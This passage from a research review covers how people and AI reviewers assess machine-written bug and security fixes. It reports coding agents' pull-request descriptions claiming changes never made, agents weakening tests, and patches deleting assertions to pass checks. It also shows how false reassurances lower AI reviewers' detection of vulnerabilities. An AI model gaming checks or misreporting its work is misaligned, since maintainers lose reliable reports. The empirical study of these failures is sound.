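All 33 patches replace NaN with an ordinary number, so the bottom row does not distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. The row for `n1n2prod` does, if the reader realises that the value should be the product of the two sample sizes. As with Collector-Sahab, the reader has to work out what the values mean, but here the table makes the relevant comparison easy.

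Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 20 students and eight professionals. Each participant worked on three bugs, one with iFix, one with InPaFer (a tool that filters patches using the user's answers to questions), and one with only the list of patches. They could use a normal debugger for all three.

| Method | Chose the correct patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.5 minutes |
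| InPaFer | 26 of 28 | 11.1 minutes |
| List of patches | 20 of 28 | 11.8 minutes |

This is better evidence for traces than Collector-Sahab's ratings are, because it measures decisions. With iFix, 27 of the 28 never opened the debugger, so the tables seem to have replaced much of the debugging. But some of the benefit must have come from grouping the patches, which the study did not test separately with people.

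The task was also easier in one way than ordinary review, because participants were looking for a correct patch in a list that contained one. A reviewer who receives a single patch from a coding agent has to consider that it may be wrong, and has no better patch to compare it with. The patches came from a tool released in 2021, so the experiment does not show how well the tables work on fixes by current models.

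Other recent tools follow AutoSD in using a debugger, but often to help the model more than the reviewer. In *DebugHarness* (2026), a model examines the running program until it identifies a likely cause. It may stop before fully verifying this hypothesis and rely on tests of the patch to correct it. The tool in *DebugRepair* (2026) uses debugging information to revise failed patches and outputs a set of plausible patches. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) applies AutoSD's cycle to generating tests. Reviewers could benefit from the debugging records that such tools create, but only if the tools provide them.

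*ChatDBG Augmenting Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that lets a developer ask questions such as "why is x null?", which the model answers by operating the debugger. This addresses a weakness of both earlier tools, which select in advance what to show. A reviewer of the quote-deleting fix could ask what happens when the caller sends two quotation marks, but would still have to think of that question.

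Adriano (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, gave three recent models 93 combinations of debugging information about real bugs and scored the resulting explanations on six criteria. The information supplied affected the quality of the explanations, and repairs passed their tests more often when the explanations scored higher. This suggests that a poor explanation can be a warning about the fix. But a repair that passes its tests can still be wrong, and the link with pass rates does not show that a reviewer who reads a good explanation will catch a wrong fix.

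Four of the 28 participants in the iFix study suggested that the tool show a plain-language summary of the patches' runtime behaviour alongside the values. Wang and colleagues propose using a language model to explain the cause of the bug and how each patch tries to fix it, with safeguards against invented claims. AutoCodeSherpa offers one possible safeguard. It turns its explanation of a bug into conditions a computer can check, so a reviewer could run the explanation as well as the program.

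## How reviewers choose when two fixes both pass the tests

Participants in the iFix study could compare runtime values to find the correct patch. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave participants much less information in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. They showed each participant two AI-written patches for the same vulnerability, said that both compiled and passed the relevant tests, and asked which was the more appropriate fix.

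### Four vulnerabilities and eight patches

The participants were 111 master's students from software security courses at three European universities and 14 professionals from three companies. The researchers discarded responses from students who did not consent to research use or who failed most of the attention checks. The remaining 79 students and all 14 professionals each judged four pairs of patches, for a total of 372 choices.

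GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025, each wrote one patch for each of four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects:

| Project | What an attacker could do | Lines changed (GPT-4o, Claude) | Comments added (GPT-4o, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Commons Compress | Write files outside the target directory with a crafted ZIP archive | 25, 18 | 8, 4 |
| Apache Commons Imaging | Cause an endless loop with a crafted JPEG image | 49, 66 | 9, 11 |
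| Apache Commons Imaging | Cause an endless loop with a crafted RGBE image | 25, 26 | 6, 4 |
| OpenRefine | Read sensitive files with a crafted XML document | 47, 83 | 10, 9 |

A check against the ZIP vulnerability can look right and still fail. Suppose a program unpacks archives into `/data/out` and accepts any path that starts with those characters. An archive entry called `../out-private/key` resolves to `/data/out-private/key`, which passes the check but is outside that directory.

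Every patch passed tests that fail on the vulnerable code. The researchers chose pairs of patches that were not equivalent and checked by hand that each patch fixed the vulnerability without changing the original behaviour.

Participants saw a short description of the problem, the code of the affected methods, and screenshots of the two patches side by side. They could not run anything, edit the patches or look through the rest of the project. The researchers told them that both patches had passed the tests but did not show them the tests, so participants received the executable evidence only as a written claim. The patches came with no separate explanation, although the comments in the code partly served as one.

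### What predicted the choice

Before choosing, participants rated each patch from 1 to 5 on six statements. Iannone and colleagues then used the differences between the two patches' ratings to predict the choice:

> log(odds of choosing the right-hand patch) = b₀ + b₁Δ₁ + … + b₆Δ₆

Each Δ is the right-hand patch's rating on one statement minus the left-hand patch's. A one-point lead on that statement multiplied a patch's odds of being chosen by the odds ratio in the table, with the other ratings held equal.

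| Statement about the patch | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| It preserves the existing functionality | 2.6 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.5 |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.1 |
| It can be applied without further changes | 1.9 |
| I understand how it changes the code's behaviour | 1.5 (not significant) |
| I understand its intention | 1.2 (not significant) |

If two patches scored the same on everything else, a one-point lead on understanding the fix gave a patch slightly more than a 70% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead on all four significant statements raised the odds to about 25 to 1.

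Understanding how a fix worked therefore mattered, as well as believing that it worked. This lends some support to written explanations, because a good one can show how a patch removes a vulnerability. Understanding the patch's purpose made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone already knew it was meant to fix the vulnerability.

The preference may have partly shaped the ratings, since somebody who already liked a patch could have rated it higher on every statement. Also, nobody tested whether participants understood the patches as well as they thought. A reader could give the quote-deleting fix to `get_order` full marks for understanding, because it is easy to see how deleting a quotation mark stops `' OR 1=1 --`.

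The professionals made only 56 choices, too few for this analysis to find any significant predictor.

### The reasons people gave

Participants also explained each choice in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| Reason for the choice | Students | Professionals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% | 27% | 45% |
| Ease of understanding the code | 34% | 43% | 36% |
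| Robustness and functional behaviour | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| Maintainability | 19% | 25% | 20% |

Only 7% of answers mentioned preserving existing functions, although people's ratings of it best predicted which fix they chose. None of the researchers' categories covered ease of applying the patch, another significant predictor. The rating questions may have made people think about things they would not have raised themselves. If so, a question on a review form about whether a fix preserves existing behaviour could have the same effect.

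Similarly, 82% of participants said at the end that the comments in the patches had influenced their decisions, but only 8% of the explanations mentioned comments. In every round, most participants chose Claude's patch, which had fewer comments than GPT-4o's in three of the four pairs. Having more comments was evidently not enough to make participants prefer a patch, although the number of comments doesn't measure how useful they were.

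Seven answers described a conflict between the two patches. In the examples Iannone and colleagues quote, participants gave up readability or extra comments for the patch that seemed safer. One doubted whether the rejected patch would work, despite having been told that it compiled and passed its tests.

The professionals mentioned security less often than the students, and good coding practices more often (14% of answers against 3%). Both differences were statistically significant. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the earlier checks and so concentrated on other qualities. That would be reasonable if the tests were thorough, but if a wrong fix passed them, nobody would be looking for the remaining vulnerability.

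In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, only 15.0% of practitioners said they trust the output if the tests pass when verifying complicated logic in an AI-authored change. The experiment involved just 14 professionals, who could not run the tests, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do at work.

### A false label

After each choice, participants read on a new page that a human had written one of the patches and an LLM the other, and they could then choose again. The page listed the human as the author of the chosen patch in two rounds and the LLM in the other two. In fact, LLMs had written all eight patches, as the researchers told participants at the end.

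| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| LLM | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Participants kept their original choice 88% of the time, but they were almost three times as likely to abandon a patch if they believed an LLM had written it and a human had written the other one. The difference was about 11 percentage points and statistically significant, although the test treated each person's four choices as independent. Because nobody could choose again without learning a supposed author, the experiment cannot show whether the LLM label put people off or the human label reassured them.

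The professionals switched equally often under both labels. But with only 28 choices for each label, the data are still compatible with a difference as large as the students'.

The reasons people gave for their second choice reveal little about the label's effect. Nearly three-quarters did not mention authorship, including those given for 25 of the 44 switches. Some of these switches may have come from a second look at the code. In 36 of the 101 answers that discussed authorship, participants said it made no difference, and none of them switched. In another 21 they expressed more trust in humans, and in 15 they argued that a human would know more about the system or the subject. One participant switched because it was unclear how well anyone had instructed the LLM. That concern would be sensible for a real patch, but the label in this experiment contained no information.

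In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels giving the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. But engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior author's work.

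The Microsoft engineers were used to AI, and 97.8% of them generated code with it. The AI label also meant different things in the two studies. At Microsoft, a human had supposedly written the code with AI's help and remained responsible for it, whereas Iannone's participants believed that an LLM had produced the patch and that a human alternative was available. A coding agent's pull request could resemble either case, depending on whether a person has adopted the change as their own. Butler and colleagues also could not tell how many engineers had noticed the AI label in the commit message.

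The other experiments that Rahman and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted changes less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. The newer and larger *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) found no statistically supported effect of a human or AI label among 385 developers. So when practitioners say they trust AI-authored changes less, that does not reliably predict how much a label will alter a particular decision.

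### Whether the preferred patches were better

The experiment by Iannone and colleagues cannot show whether people preferred the more correct patch, because the researchers had judged all eight patches adequate. AutoSD's human study could measure accuracy because four of its 12 patches were wrong. Preferences in the Iannone experiment were still far from random, with participants initially choosing Claude's patch in 239 of 372 cases. If the researchers' assessment was right, people consistently preferred some fixes over others that were equally acceptable on security grounds.

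One participant rejected a patch because its path filter "can probably be bypassed". The researchers had checked the patches by hand and run tests for the known vulnerability, but they do not report trying new attacks on them. The participant could not try a bypass, as a reviewer with a working copy of the program could have.

Rahman and colleagues report that the 385 developers accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex. This suggests that clear code helps reviewers catch mistakes, though it does not show that a clear explanation would. Iannone and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants recognised incorrect security patches more easily than correct ones. However, participants were more inclined to adopt patches from specialised security tools than from general ones, even when the patches were incorrect.

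Based on their results, Iannone and colleagues recommend that repair tools write clearer, more maintainable patches, with comments that explain how the patch prevents the vulnerability instead of describing each line. Such comments give reviewers a claim to check. Training models or selecting patches based on reviewers' preferences is risky, because a model can also make a wrong patch tidy and well commented. The researchers insist that tools should not sacrifice security or existing functions for readability.

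They did not vary the support that came with the patches, so their results do not show whether written explanations or tests help reviewers more. A fair comparison would give some reviewers an explanation, others a test they could run, and others both. It would also include wrong patches and let reviewers reject every patch, which Iannone's participants could not do.

Running two fixes can help a reviewer choose between them even when both pass the same tests. CodeMender uses differential testing to compare old and new code, and the same method could compare two candidate fixes. For `get_order`, an input with two quotation marks would show which fix is wrong. Two sound fixes for the ZIP vulnerability might also differ, for example if one skipped a dangerous entry and the other rejected the whole archive. The reviewer could then learn from a written explanation which behaviour the project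 wants.

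## Descriptions and tests in pull requests written by coding agents

Iannone and colleagues checked their eight patches by hand before anyone reviewed them. Coding agents send fixes to public projects without that check, each with a title, a description and sometimes tests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. Most researchers use a subset that includes comments, reviews and code changes for 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 8,106 bug fixes in this subset, more than half of them from Codex.

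The dataset shows what agents attached to their changes and whether projects merged them, but not whether a fix was correct. A project can merge a wrong fix or close a good one. If pull requests with a certain kind of description or test have a higher merge rate, the reason may be something else, such as easier tasks. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) notes that a repository enters the dataset only if somebody has used an agent there, so the projects are not a random sample of GitHub. The agents date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

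### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that did not fit the code in 23,247 closed pull requests. They gave each request a score from 0 to 1:

> s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

Scope, the first part of the score, measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second part measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files that the description mentions, such as tests. The third measures whether the language fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 such mismatches, or 1.7%.

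If an agent fixed `get_order` and wrote "Adds a regression test" without changing a test file, its description would lose marks for file types. The explanation of the quote-deleting fix would probably score well because it is short, describes a small bug fix and mentions no missing files. The score can drop for some false statements about what changed, but not for a false reason for thinking the change is right.

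Two of the researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Of the 31 requests that the score flagged, 23 had a serious mismatch, a precision of 0.74. The score missed 19 of the 42 serious mismatches, a recall of 0.55. The 1.7% is therefore probably too low. About 3% of the unflagged requests in the sample had a serious mismatch, and if the same were true across the dataset, the total would be between 4% and 5%. This estimate is rough because low scores were more common in the sample than in the dataset.

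Gong and colleagues then classified the partial or serious mismatches in 432 descriptions. Of these descriptions, 45.4% reported a change that the agent had not made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Among those for bug fixes, 53.5% reported a change that the agent had not made.

Projects accepted far fewer of the flagged requests:

| Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
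|---|---|---|---|
| All | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| Bug fixes | 113 of 5,319 (2.1%) | 17.7% | 73.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| All agents except Copilot | 172 of 20,572 (0.8%) | about 62% | about 82% |

The researchers describe the overall gap as "51.7% lower acceptance", but 51.7 is the difference in percentage points. Relative to 80.0%, acceptance was about 65% lower.

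Copilot accounts for much of the gap, which shrinks from about 52 points to 20 without it (last row). Copilot opens a pull request before it writes the code. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that in 99% of Copilot's requests with tests, its commits had not changed any files when the request opened. If the agent fails at that point or the developer loses interest, the request contains a description of planned work and no code. Such a request would count as a mismatch and nobody would merge it, but it would not have misled a reviewer into thinking the fix was finished.

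Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that they found such cases, but they do not report how many. A mismatch between description and code still predicted lower acceptance after they controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but they did not analyse finished pull requests separately.

Flagged requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for other merged requests. The breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 flagged requests that were merged, implies an average of about 34 hours, so a few very slow requests seem to have raised the overall average.

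Agents' descriptions do not seem much worse than people's. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared merged pull requests using embeddings, which represent text or code as lists of numbers so that software can estimate how similar their meanings are. Agents' descriptions were slightly closer to their code than people's were. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual commits, the saved steps within a pull request, better than people did but summarised whole requests slightly worse. Embeddings are imprecise for this purpose. When Gong and colleagues tried one to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right.

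Better descriptions and commit messages do not reliably get a pull request merged. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 pull requests and found that stating what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance. Developers valued explanations of the purpose and the code because they preserve the reasons for a change. Among the 675 agent-written pull requests in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), commit messages that gave both the change and the reason for it did not consistently raise acceptance. Explanations may still help whoever has to change the code later, which merge rates do not measure.

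### Tests that agents include

Haque and colleagues counted a pull request as containing tests if it added or modified at least one test file. The share of pull requests containing tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For bug fixes, it ranged from 27% with Cursor to 46% with Copilot. The table covers closed pull requests of every type.

| Agent | Median lines changed (without tests, with tests) | Median hours to close (without, with) | Merged (without, with) |
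|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183, 1,736 | 1.0, 4.2 | 70.6%, 72.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 39, 133 | 0.03, 0.01 | 86.2%, 85.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 49, 323 | 5.5, 24.1 | 53.8%, 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139, 852 | 0.6, 7.0 | 75.6%, 71.6% |
| Devin | 78, 335 | 3.4, 38.7 | 60.6%, 44.1% |

Pull requests with tests were several times larger than those without and, except with Codex, took longer to close. Merge rates for the two groups differed by four percentage points or less for every agent except Devin, whose pull requests with tests were merged much less often.

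Maintainers may not care much whether an agent includes tests. Or tests could make a merge more likely while the larger changes they accompany make it less likely, so that the two effects cancel out. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may have run the tests or may just have had more code to read. Some tests also needed more work, and agents or developers later revised Devin's initial test files in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for Codex.

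Many merged requests may have received little review. Half of the Codex requests with tests closed in less than a minute, so any careful review must have happened before the request opened. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people approved more agent-written code over time and scrutinised it less, though the agents' code may have improved. Among requests linked to a GitHub issue, where somebody had probably asked for the change, those with tests were merged more often than those without for Claude Code and Cursor, but less often for the other three agents.

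These figures measure the presence of test files, not their quality, so a request counts even if the agent weakened an existing test to make it pass. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) measured coverage, the share of code that tests execute. Among requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. For bug fixes, however, a test can be useful without increasing coverage. The regression test for `get_order` runs the same three lines as the existing test with `1001`, so it adds no coverage, but only the new test detects the injection.

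Human-written tests may cover no more of the code than tests written with agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares agent-supported and human pull requests that changed both tests and production code, and finds no detectable difference in coverage of the changed classes (50.7% against 49.5%). For a bug fix, running the new test on the unfixed code is more informative than measuring coverage. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, includes this check for 30 merged fixes. For datasets as large as AIDev, researchers have mostly counted files instead of running this check.

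### Why projects reject agents' fixes

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. The researchers left out Codex because they could not reliably identify its contribution. Projects rejected 1,497 of the 3,225 fixes from the other four agents, or 46.4%. The researchers read the discussions and test results for a random sample of 306 rejected fixes.

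| Reason for rejection | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |
| Inactivity | 53 | 17.3% |
| Agent failed or became unreachable | 23 | 7.5% |
| Build or automated tests failed | 21 | 6.9% |
| Replaced by another pull request | 18 | 5.9% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 17 | 5.6% |
| Wrong approach | 8 | 2.6% |
| Other stated reasons | 15 | 4.9% |

Failing builds and tests account for only 6.9% of the sample, or about 14% of the cases with a known reason. Their effect could be greater, because a maintainer who sees a failed test may ignore the request until it closes for inactivity. Even so, the table shows that rejection is not necessarily a judgement on the evidence. Many fixes were rejected because nobody pursued them or because the agent stopped working, and a better test or explanation might not have changed the outcome.

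A description that doesn't match the code can also help a reviewer find the fault. To illustrate an incorrect fix, the researchers quote a maintainer who wrote that "this PR is not doing what it says". The description helped because it stated what the code should do, so the maintainer could see that the code didn't do it.

### Judging the evidence by reading it

Counting test files cannot show whether the tests suit the change. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure this using 1,454 pairs of pull requests, each with one request by an agent and one by a person. They paired requests from the same repository that were within 90 days of each other and matched their sizes as closely as they could.

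The VeeReview tool looks for work and a suitable check of that work at four levels. For example, a change to how two components communicate should come with evidence that somebody tested them together. At three levels, a language model reads the description, code, test results and any linked issue, then judges whether both the work and the check are present. It must cite evidence that exists. At the fourth level, a fixed rule checks whether production code changed and whether there is a new test or an existing test file with a related name. Neither the wording of the description nor the quality of the test can affect the result, so the quote-deleting fix would satisfy the rule if its regression test were attached.

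The gap in the table is the share of agents' pull requests with both halves minus the share of people's, in percentage points. The adjusted gap is an estimate of what the gap would be if both groups' pull requests had the same mix of sizes, linked issues and test changes.

| Work and its check | Decided by | Gap | Adjusted gap | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | Model | +16.8 | +6.8 | 4% |
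| System design and system test | Model | +18.0 | +10.7 | 32% |
| Architecture and integration test | Model | +16.3 | +10.8 | 60% |
| Module design and unit test | Rule | +6.1 | −1.2 | 44% |

The agents scored better than people at all four levels, although Dautovi and Wu had expected them to leave more work unchecked. Agents also linked an issue in 29.7% of their pull requests, compared with 11.6% for people, which gave the model more text to assess. After adjustment, the gap disappeared at the level decided by the rule and shrank at the other three. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's judgement partly reflects how a pull request is presented rather than how well somebody verified it.

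That is plausible, but the comparison is indirect. The rule and the model covered different questions, so agents may really have done better on some and not on others. Adjusting for test changes also removes part of what the rule measures. Without that adjustment, the gap under the rule was +3.1 points (95% interval −0.4 to +7.1).

VeeReview also failed its own calibration test. Before the study, Dautovi and Wu required at least 80% agreement with human labels at every level. Two outside raters labelled 25 pull requests, and agreement with the final labels ranged from 4% to 60%. But the raters barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test may therefore have failed partly because even people could not consistently judge from a pull request whether the evidence was adequate.

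The model's answers were also unstable. In a small test, a quarter of the comparisons between identical runs gave a different result, while the rule always gave the same one. In 21 of the 77 cases where the model wrote that a request added no test, the request contained a test file. A reviewer can correct this mistake by looking at the list of changed files.

### How wording affects AI reviewers

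The effect of a pull request's presentation on its review matters more as AI takes over reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. Experiments can test the effect of wording directly by changing the text around the code but not the code itself.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight language models whether functions were vulnerable. In one comparison, they told the models that the code either had or had not passed its security checks before merging. With C and C++ code, seven of the models detected 8 to 22 percentage points fewer of the real vulnerabilities when told that it had passed. The eighth, GPT 5.2, hardly changed. Telling the models that the code had not passed did not make them better at distinguishing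 vulnerable code from safe code, because they also flagged more safe code. A description that reports passing checks, as GitHub's agent can write, may therefore make an AI reviewer less likely to flag a fault, even if the checks were irrelevant to it.

Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false reassurances do more harm than false alarms. They gave AI reviewers notes from a program-analysis tool about vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Notes falsely stating that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely stating that a fixed function still lacked its check never significantly reduced accuracy, and often improved it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

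An explanation of a fix is nearly always a reassurance, which is the kind of text these reviewers are least likely to question. For example, the explanation of the quote-deleting fix includes the claim that "an injected condition stays inside the string".

An explanation can mislead even if its author doesn't intend it to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on tasks other than code. A plain, plausible explanation reduced their rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive text reduced it by 12.5. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found a related effect when models had to choose the better of two pieces of code, including repairs. Prompt cues favouring one option made the models more likely to choose it, which improved accuracy if that option was right and reduced it if it was wrong.

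The size of the effect depends on the model and the kind of text. Liu and Gao cite a test of 100 samples in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. None of these experiments measured how an agent's ordinary pull request description affects the review of a real fix.

Liu and Gao's best instruction telling a model to be sceptical worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. Checking each claim against the code in a separate step, then showing the reviewing model which claims had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was given false reassurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

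## Fixes that stop the exploit and are still wrong

The most convincing reassurance about a security fix is that someone ran the exploit and it no longer works. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how often such a fix is still wrong. They built PVBench, a collection of 209 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in 20 open-source C and C++ projects, and had three AI repair systems fix them again.

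The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the project's existing tests. The researchers then ran the tests that the developers had written to go with the real fix. The repair systems had never seen these tests, and 1,250 of the patches (42.3%) failed them.

### A crash in PHP's `range()`

In the programming language PHP, `range()` takes two endpoints and lists the values between them, which are characters if the endpoints are letters and numbers if the endpoints are numbers. PHP stores each value's type as a code, with 5 for a floating-point number and 6 for a string. To choose between characters and numbers, the function added the endpoints' type codes. A sum below 12, twice the code for a string, was supposed to mean that at least one endpoint was a number.

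This check gave the wrong result for `range(9.9, '0')`. The first endpoint had code 5 and the second had code 7, which PHP normally uses for arrays. The codes added up to 12, so PHP treated both endpoints as strings, tried to read 9.9 as text and crashed.

The developers replaced the sum with a check on each code:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)              /* before */
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)   /* after  */
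```

Since 5 is below 6, the call now goes to the code for numbers. The machine-written fix did not change the sum. Further down, just before the function reads the text, it added a check that raises an error unless both endpoints are strings.

| | Old PHP | Developers' fix | Machine-written fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(9.9, '0')` | crashes | returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 | raises an error |
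| Developers' new test | fails | passes | fails |

Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, about 18,700 in all. But according to the PHP manual, `range()` accepts a mixture of numbers and strings and returns numbers if either endpoint is numeric. The call that caused the crash was therefore valid, and with the machine's fix, a program that makes it still doesn't get its list.

### What the developers' tests check

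Engineers who replay an exploit that crashes a program usually check only whether it still crashes. The developers' tests also specify what the program should do instead. Yu and colleagues found that tests do this in three ways, depending on the kind of software.

| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output checking: compare the program's output with a stored copy | 11, including PHP and the compiler project LLVM | `range(9.9, '0')` must print the ten numbers |
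| Intermediate checking: call a library's functions in turn and check each result | 4, including HDF5, a library for scientific data | The call that used to crash must return a failure code |
| Self-checking: run a script that contains its own checks | 5, including CPython, the standard version of Python | `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` must raise a `TypeError` |

The CPython test also tries `sys.remote_exec(0, 123)`, which was not in the original reproducer.

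Developers usually create such a test by running the reproducer on the fixed program and recording the result, so the test is reliable only if the fix is correct. If a repair system did this with its own patch for `range()`, it would record the error message as the expected output, and the test would pass. The method is therefore better suited to evaluating repair systems than to everyday repair, where nobody has the right fix yet.

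### How often plausible fixes failed

Each system made five attempts at each vulnerability with each of two models from 2025, which gives 1,045 attempts per row.

| System | Model | Passed exploit replay and existing tests | Share of those that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 49.8% |
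| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 42.0% |

PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 got almost six times as many patches through the first stage as SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, but about the same share of each system's passing patches failed the second stage. A system's success rate on exploit replay and existing tests is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer can trust the patches that pass.

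The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, every patch that passed the first stage failed the developers' tests, while for another 65, every such patch passed them. Generating more patches and choosing the most common design would not have helped with the 59.

Yu and colleagues read all 1,250 failed patches and sorted them by why they failed. Of these, 54.4% broke a documented rule about how the software should behave, as the `range()` fix did. Another 41.2% changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed, which the researchers took as a sign that the system had misidentified the cause of the bug.

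One of these concerned Python's `ast` module, which represents programs as trees of objects. Deleting the list of fields from the basic tree class and then creating an object made Python crash in a general-purpose function that searches lists. The machine-generated patch made that function return an error when it received no list. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it stops if the field list is missing, because the documentation requires every concrete class to have one.

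The remaining 4.4% were in the right place and respected the documentation but used poor technique. In LLVM, a patch tried to detect an overflow by checking whether adding a positive size to a number made it smaller. C++ leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume the overflow never happens and delete the check.

### Whether the tests are too strict

A developer's test reflects one developer's decision about how the code should behave. In HDF5, for example, a safe fix could fail the test because it returned a different error code. Some of the 1,250 patches may therefore have been valid alternatives.

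Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing only vulnerabilities whose real fix left the program's features unchanged. They also compared the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests with the developers' own fixes:

| Comparison with the developers' fix | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Works, but is less clearly correct | 208 | 12.2% |
| Gets round a check instead of fixing the fault | 172 | 10.1% |
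| Works, but needs more time or memory | 56 | 3.3% |

The 74.4% figure shows that a patch that passes the tests is usually right, but the objection concerns patches that fail. The second and fourth rows are more relevant to that objection. Together they contain 264 working patches that passed despite differing from the developers' design, so the tests left some room for alternatives.

The third row shows that the tests were sometimes too lenient. Some patches stopped a program from failing an assertion (a built-in check that some condition holds) by deleting the assertion. Others changed a variable just before it to make the condition true. Counting these 172 patches along with the 1,250 that failed, 48.2% of the patches that passed the first stage were wrong.

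Nobody has counted how many of the patches PVBench rejected were valid alternative fixes. The researchers had no category for these when they sorted the failed patches. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), which covers 20 vulnerabilities, reports that five of the benchmark's security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points but did not change the ranking. Even if a quarter of PVBench's rejected patches were valid, about 38% of the patches that passed the first stage would still be wrong.

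### Reading 630 patches by hand

Team Atlanta avoided the problem of strict tests by having people judge the patches. The team tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on 63 vulnerabilities in 24 C and Java projects. Security experts had written these vulnerabilities for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated bug finding and repair run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each agent had up to three attempts and received the error output whenever its patch did not compile, failed the existing tests or still crashed on the reproducer.

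The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches and cross-checked 456 of them. Of the patches that had passed every automatic check, about 20% were wrong in the best combination and about 40% in the weakest.

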